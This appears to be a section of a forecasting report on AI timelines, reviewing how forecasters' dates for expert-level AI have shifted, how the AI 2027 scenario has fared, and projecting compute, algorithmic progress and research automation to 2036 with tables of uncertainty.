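In 2020, Cotra put the median date for AI that transforms the economy at about 2050, based on comparisons with the computation done by the human brain. Nobody can check that forecast yet, but we can see how far forecasters' dates have moved. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians of two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about 1.5 years in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

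| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | none recorded |
| November 2020 | 2030 | none recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast was almost the same in January 2026 as in November 2020, while Lifland's was 25 years earlier than in 2021. Lifland made his forecast a decade earlier in 2022 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks. In 2025, both made their forecasts later, partly because progress was slower than in their scenario *AI 2027* and partly because they had corrected or replaced their models. Lifland's median moved by four years in seven months.

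The forecasts moved earlier in April 2026 because of both new data and new judgments. Time horizons were doubling faster than the two forecasters had assumed. Kokotajlo also decided, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, that full automation of coding would require an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three. At four months per doubling, that decision alone brings the date forward by about six months. The August forecasts were slightly earlier again, and in November METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a much larger shift.

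AI company leaders have generally given earlier dates than either forecaster. Todd finds the leaders only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, and suggests reading their "six months" as 6 to 18 months. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this forecast will be clearly wrong by mid-2027.

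### How *AI 2027* has done

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development by 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median estimates were later, so they expected progress to be slower than in the scenario.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the quantitative measures were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this to about 75% in July. In August, the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging.

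The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The least accurate prediction in the August grading was about how much the public cares about AI. China had not begun the predicted drive to merge its AI projects, though its best models were about seven months behind, close to the predicted six.

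The forecasters graded their own work, and their choices affect the result. By August they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one for SWE-bench Verified. Dropping them may explain some of the apparent improvement from 65%. Still, most critics expected the scenario to fail by a much wider margin than any of these grades indicates.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* forecast the following five years. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the first four. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, does not quantify the forecast's errors in the post.

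### A model that depended on one parameter

The dates in *AI 2027* came partly from a model of METR's time horizon. In June 2025, a computational physicist published a long critique of it. The main target was a version in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months

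However large *n* is, the total stays below 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite by early 2029, whatever its length in 2025.

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of work. Getting there from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings, or 73 months if each takes 4.5 months, but only 37 months if each doubling after the first takes 10% less time than the one before. If the horizon had started at an absurdly short 15 nanoseconds, the steady version would take more than 13 years longer, but the accelerating version would take only eight months longer. The accelerating version's result depends almost entirely on the 10% figure, for which the model included no range of uncertainty and the critic found no good evidence.

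The forecasters accepted several corrections and paid the critic $500. Together with other fixes, these corrections moved Lifland's median in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters still defended the accelerating curve, arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. They also thought an imperfect model was better than intuition alone.

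That argument supports some acceleration eventually, but not 10% per doubling from 2025 onwards. By February 2026, the 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model. This was too early to show whether growth was accelerating, because the steady and accelerating versions are only about two weeks apart after two doublings.

The group's August 2026 model can instead use the factor by which AI speeds up coding. In a simplified version, the excess of this factor over one doubles at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made coding twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that full automation of coding would correspond to a factor of 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. If the current factor were only 1.2, the top of the range from METR's early-2026 trial,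 it would take about 33 months. This forecast depends less on the shape of the curve and more on the current speedup, which nobody has measured well.

### Why forecasts missed

New methods were the most common cause of underestimates. Reasoning models, for example, sped up growth in the ECI from late 2024. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI had warned that such breakthroughs are inherently hard to predict. A forecast to 2036 leaves more time both for these surprises and for a method to stop producing gains.

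Some forecasters misread the S-curve in benchmark scores. Todd admits missing that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Low scores on a new benchmark therefore made models look further from solving it than they were.

Benchmarks that are easier than the work they represent cause the opposite error, making models look more capable of that work than they are. SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of small, well-specified fixes, so a score above 80% did not mean that a model could replace a software engineer. The gap between benchmark and work can close quickly when a computer can check both, as in mathematics.

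Slow adoption explains some overestimates of AI's effects on society, but forecasters have also relied on that explanation too much. Companies bought AI much faster than even enthusiasts expected. Changing how an organisation works takes longer than buying AI, and the effects take longer still to show up in national statistics.

### How much error to expect

The table gives the errors for which there are data. The columns show how far ahead the forecast looked.

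| Forecast | One year | Up to two years | About five years | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | no clear record | up to 10x too high since Grok 4, unless a larger run is secret | from 4x too low to 11x too high | recently too high |
| Benchmark scores | actual gain 0.6 to 1.7 times the forecast | FrontierMath solved at least three months early | Todd's FrontierMath forecast for 2030 nearly met in 2026 | too slow |
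| AI company revenue | about 2x too low | 2026 forecast passed five months early | no data | too low |
| Public concern | about 3x too high | no data | no data | too high |
| Dates for abilities not yet visible | no data | 28 years too late for a famous mathematics problem | medians moved by 0 to 25 years | usually too late |

For a benchmark on which models are already improving, a one-year forecast should range from about half to twice the predicted gain. Beyond two years, the range should extend further towards faster progress. Past results justify a similar adjustment to revenue forecasts, but those forecasts are of little use for predicting research. For training compute, the record supports a five-year range of about a factor of ten above or below the forecast, and limits on money and chips now make a result below the forecast more likely.

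Forecasts of dates need the widest ranges. Those of two well-informed colleagues in the same group differed by 31 years in 2021 and still by about four years in April 2026. The record gives little reason to trust a date decades away for an ability that models show no sign of, but the delays of 2025 show that near-term forecasts can also be too early.

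## Projecting research ability to 2036 and measuring the uncertainty

Forecasting research ability in 2036 requires combining growth in compute with improvements in algorithms, then estimating what the resulting models could do. The projection here is original to this report.

### Effective compute in 2036

Effective compute is the product of the gains from compute and algorithms, so their orders of magnitude add. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, they contribute 4.8 orders of magnitude by 2036 on every path. If algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms contribute 0.68 orders for each order of compute.

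| Path | Compute | Algorithms, if they depend on compute | Algorithms, if they do not | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-spending | 2.2 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 3.7 to 7.0 |
| Slowing | 4.6 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.7 to 9.4 |
| Steady | 7.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.8 |

The totals range from 3.7 to 11.8 orders of magnitude, or from about 5,000 to almost 600 billion times today's effective compute. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points for each 15-fold increase, that is a gain of 44 to 140 points. With flat spending, the gain is 44 points if algorithms depend on compute and 83 if they don't.

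The yearly rate of algorithmic progress has a limited effect on the projection. A higher rate means that effective compute also grew faster in the past, so each order of magnitude added fewer ECI points. For rates from twofold to sixfold, the flat-spending path gains between 73 and 95 points if algorithms are independent, and 44 points regardless of the rate if they are dependent, because capability then follows compute.

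AI's own contribution to AI research and greater use of inference compute could both raise these figures, but the projection leaves them out. Developers can increase inference compute for a single important problem. OpenAI's agents wrote more than 100 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an 80,000 Hours guide by Benjamin Todd updated in October 2026, equates this to over 1,000 years of human thinking.

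### Why the two errors go together

Between the flat-spending and steady paths, compute varies by 2.4 orders of magnitude on either side of the middle. If algorithmic progress depends on compute, it varies by 1.6 orders on either side. The two errors then add directly, to plus or minus 4.0 orders, because a future with little compute also has slow algorithmic progress. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares would give plus or minus 2.9, but that method assumes the errors are independent.

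In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast about progress to 2040, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman say algorithmic progress most likely depends on compute growth in this way. If compute growth fell to a tenth of its current rate, they would expect algorithmic progress to fall to a tenth as well. Hiring more people might not help much. Whitfill and colleagues think staff growth could plausibly slow along with compute growth, since both have the same causes.

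The errors are also linked in ways that make them partly cancel. When outsiders overestimate the compute behind a model, they underestimate the efficiency of its algorithms by the same factor. Anthropic's recent disclosure therefore lowers estimates of its compute and raises estimates of its algorithmic efficiency, but leaves estimates of its effective compute unchanged. AI researchers could also keep improving algorithms after compute growth slows, if labour can replace experiments.

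### Desk work that a computer can check

The time horizon is the best guide here, because it measures well-specified tasks with checkable results. A doctorate takes roughly four years, or 8,000 working hours, which is 200 times a horizon of 40 hours. If algorithms depend on compute, models would reach a 50% chance of completing a checkable project of that size at these dates:

| Path | From seven-month doubling | From four-month doubling |
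|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2031 | 2029 |
| Slowing | 2033 | late 2029 |
| Flat-spending | 2042 | 2034 |

Models would keep getting better and cheaper as research tools on every path. Even on the flat-spending path, they would work as agents on projects of roughly a year or more by 2036. Replacing researchers is harder to forecast, because someone still has to choose which questions to study. Mathematics already has many open problems, so AI could do most of the solving there long before it learned to pose good problems itself.

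Sevilla and Edelman expected something similar for 2030. In the scenario they considered most likely, AI would by then have done most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics, after a mathematician had pointed it in the right direction. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026 closely fits that description and came about four years early. Sevilla and Edelman disagreed about whether engineers would still review AI's code in 2030. One thought companies would insist on it, while the other expected customers to choose cheaper products from companies that had stopped reviewing it.

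### Laboratory work

Compute matters much less in a field that depends on physical experiments. The speed-ups below come from the simple automation formula and assume that AI does its tasks 100 times faster and takes over 80% of desk work on the flat-spending path, 95% on the slowing path and 99% on the steady path. These shares are illustrative, since nobody has measured how ECI points translate into automated research.

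| Path | Field with only desk work | Field with half its time in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Flat-spending | 4.8x | 1.7x |
| Slowing | 16.8x | 1.9x |
| Steady | 50x | 2.0x |

The steady path has about 60,000 times as much compute as the flat-spending path, but the laboratory field advances less than 20% faster on it. The price of laboratory robots and the length of clinical trials would therefore be more useful than the compute trend for forecasting the state of biology in 2036.

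Sevilla and Edelman estimate that about 30% of working time in the United States goes to tasks that people could do entirely remotely. AI needs robots for most of the rest. They estimate that a humanoid robot cost $100,000 to $1 million in 2025 and worked less well than a person. At the lower price, $100 billion buys only a million robots. On their timeline, a very large robot workforce exists by about 2038, after this forecast ends in 2036.

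Unskilled workers guided by AI might provide cheaper help. One of the speakers suggests that AI could watch a worker through a phone camera and explain each step, turning skilled manual work into unskilled work. The other doubts this would change much, because the new workers would still need machines. The trial in which language models did little to help laboratory novices is another reason for doubt, though it used models from mid-2025.

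| Path | Checkable desk work in 2036 | Laboratory work in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat-spending | Tools everywhere. Agents complete projects of about a year or longer. People choose the questions. | Tools and agents plan experiments and analyse data. People do most of the physical work. |
| Slowing | Agents complete projects of many years. Replacement is plausible in parts of mathematics and software. | Agents run automated laboratories where results come quickly. People run the rest. |
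| Steady | Replacement is plausible wherever a computer can check the result. | Replacement is plausible only where robots can do the physical steps. |

### Work that no benchmark covers

Researchers also choose problems, judge whether a surprising result is worth pursuing, and guess which treatment will help patients. We don't have several years of scores for any of these skills, so there is no trend to extend. If the ECI rose by 44 points, or by 140, we still wouldn't know whether models had become good at any of them.

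Building a suitable benchmark is difficult. Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, an index of its forecasting work, summarises a May 2026 essay by Greg Burnham on what should follow the classic reasoning tests. Burnham thinks designers must give up at least one of four features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and tasks at which human experts still do better. A test of research judgment would probably need long tasks that are hard to grade. If it takes five years to tell whether a research problem was a good choice, forecasters would get at most two rounds of results before 2036.

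The lack of a trend does not show that models will stay poor at this work. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

If the gap persisted, according to 80,000 Hours, AI would automate the checkable tasks and leave the long, ill-defined ones to people. Revenue would level off, cheaper open models would catch up, and investors would have less reason to pay for larger training runs. Failure on unmeasured work would then eventually slow the measured trends too. Todd's main reply is that METR has found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its set. Those tasks are still much tidier than running a research programme.

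### Four kinds of uncertainty

**Measurement error** is a mistake in estimating how capable models are now. Estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, range from 11 hours to more than 270, a factor of about 25. An error of that size remains a factor of about 25 in a projection ten years out.

**Parameter error** means using the right kind of curve with the wrong growth rate. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Using 135 days instead of 210 makes the projected horizon about 4 times longer after two years and about 800 times longer after ten.

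A forecast can follow the wrong curve for years before anyone notices, because different curves can look alike at first. The table compares an exponential that doubles every seven months with two alternatives that start at almost the same pace. One is an S-curve that levels off at 10,000 times the starting horizon. The other is an accelerating curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in the *AI 2027* model. The ceiling and the 10% are both arbitrary.

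| Curve | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 11x | 370x | 9,400x |
| Exponential | 11x | 380x | 145,000x |
| Accelerating | 16x | 360,000x | infinite after 5.8 years |

Five years of perfect data would barely distinguish the S-curve from the exponential. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that people strongly disagree about how much the horizon trend will accelerate, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". This disagreement is one reason they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

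**Breaks** are events that change the trend itself. A war over Taiwan is the clearest example, because TSMC makes the world's leading AI chips there. In February 2025, the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. If the yearly risk stays constant, the chance is about 11% over two years and 44% over ten. Todd expects that an invasion would destroy most of TSMC's factories, and that new ones in the United States could restore some supply within a couple of years.

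Governments or companies could also slow development on purpose. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. They did not ask for a pause now. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that 64% of Americans held that view. Some AI company leaders wanted a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage. In a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Support for a slowdown is substantial, but this evidence isn't enough to estimate how likely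 one is. A complete two-year halt would reduce progress by up to 28 ECI points at the current pace.

If funding collapsed, compute could fall to the flat-spending path or below it. A new method could instead speed up progress, as reasoning models did in 2024. Todd counts a new source of progress every one or two years, and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning, about once a decade. A forecast to 2036 should therefore allow for roughly one fundamental advance.

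The next table shows how far apart two reasonable assumptions of each kind put the time horizon.

| Kind of uncertainty | Assumptions compared | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Horizon today is 11 or 270 hours | 25x | 25x | 25x |
| Parameter | Doubling every 210 or 135 days | 4x | 28x | 800x |
| Curve | S-curve or accelerating curve | 1.5x | 1,000x | no limit |
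| Break in spending | Steady or flat-spending path | 3x | 40x | 3,400x |

Measurement error is the largest source of uncertainty over two years, so better tests of current models would improve a forecast for 2028 more than a better theory would. Over five years, the shape of the curve matters most, followed by spending and the growth rate. Over ten years, the shape of the curve and breaks in trends matter most. If a forecaster rules out acceleration, the comparison is between the S-curve and the exponential, which differ only 15-fold after ten years. A break in spending would then be the largest source of uncertainty for 2036.

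### Published views of the 2030s

Forecasters usually give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as people. Their definitions and methods vary.

Sevilla and Edelman extended Epoch AI's trends and made rough guesses where the trends ran out. They expected compute growth to slow to between 2.5-fold and 3-fold a year because training runs would stop getting longer, but they still expected the largest run to reach about 10^29 FLOP in 2030. One of them named 2034 and the other 2035 as the most likely year for AI to do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person. The 90% range for the 2035 estimate was 2027 to 2045 or 2050. One of them also put the median perhaps a decade after the most likely year, seeing more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. They said the forecasting method stops working by 2040.

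The reasoning behind 2034 was that GPT-4 took about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-2, models in 2030 would have 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4, and the remaining tasks might need 100 times more than the 2030 models. Neither speaker claimed to know which tasks would remain.

80,000 Hours gives a 40% chance of AI with transformative effects within the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives more slowly but before 2036, and a 30% chance of other outcomes, including decades of near-normal life. Todd says these figures can change by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. He expects the compute available for training to at least triple each year until 2028. After that, the supply of chip-making machines might limit growth in world chip production to 20% a year. With efficiency improving by 30% a year, compute would then grow by about half each year, even if investors were willing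 to keep spending more. The flat-spending path has almost the same growth after 2028, but for a different reason. In either case, a developer could still give its largest run a bigger share of the total.

Recent forecasts from people who follow AI closely mostly give earlier dates. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI could outperform top experts before 2028, assuming that AI research labour speeds up progress before compute growth slows. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, although he had argued that AI's inability to keep learning on the job was a serious obstacle.

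In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's report on Anthropic concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence later mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in other fields, where data may be slow to collect. Tadepalli also thinks that growth in compute for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration, which would make the acceleration partly dependent on the compute trend.

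Expert surveys give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports what a long-running panel of AI scientists, economists, and industry and policy experts predicted about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. Superforecasters had a median of 2047.

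The panel's forecasts have been too slow for work that can be checked. Experts expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos while the survey was still open. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, but even if the horizon doubles only every seven months from Mythos's level, it will reach eight hours in early 2027. A year before that survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened in September 2026. These errors are only weak evidence against the panel's 2050 median for AGI, because AGI as the panel defines it would also have to do the ill-defined work that such tests leave out.

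The question's wording is another complication, since it asks what other panellists will agree on. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report after a reader showed that it had misdescribed the results of a similar question, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Wording matters in other surveys too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that match people at most professions was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The 2023 median for full automation of labour was more than 69 years after that date. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a faster shift on Metaculus, where the median for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026.

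Some forecasters accept the benchmark trends but still expect human-level AI to take decades. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who differs from Eli Lifland mainly in thinking that benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress towards human-level AI. Faster growth in compute would therefore do little to change his view, while evidence that models could handle whole jobs would change it much more.

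| Forecast | Date and method | Result | Compute assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026, model and extrapolations | 35% to 65% before 2028 | AI labour speeds up progress before compute slows |
| 80,000 Hours | October 2026, judgment based on inputs | 70% before 2036 | At least 3x a year to 2028, then perhaps 1.5x |
| Sevilla and Edelman, Epoch AI | 2025, trends and guesses | 2034 or 2035 | 10^29 FLOP in 2030, slower growth afterwards |
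| Metaculus | April 2026, public forecasts | 2032 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026, expert panel | 2050, if before 2100 | None stated |
| AI researchers | 2023, survey | 2047 | None stated |

Compute assumptions alone could explain much of the difference between forecast dates. The guess behind Sevilla and Edelman's date implies a training run of about 10^31 FLOP. Starting from Grok 4's level, training compute reaches that level in 2033 on the steady path, 2036 on the slowing path and 2048 on the flat-spending path. The last date is close to the expert panel's median. If the remaining tasks needed ten times more compute, the date would come a little over a year later on the steady path but almost six years later on the flat-spending path.
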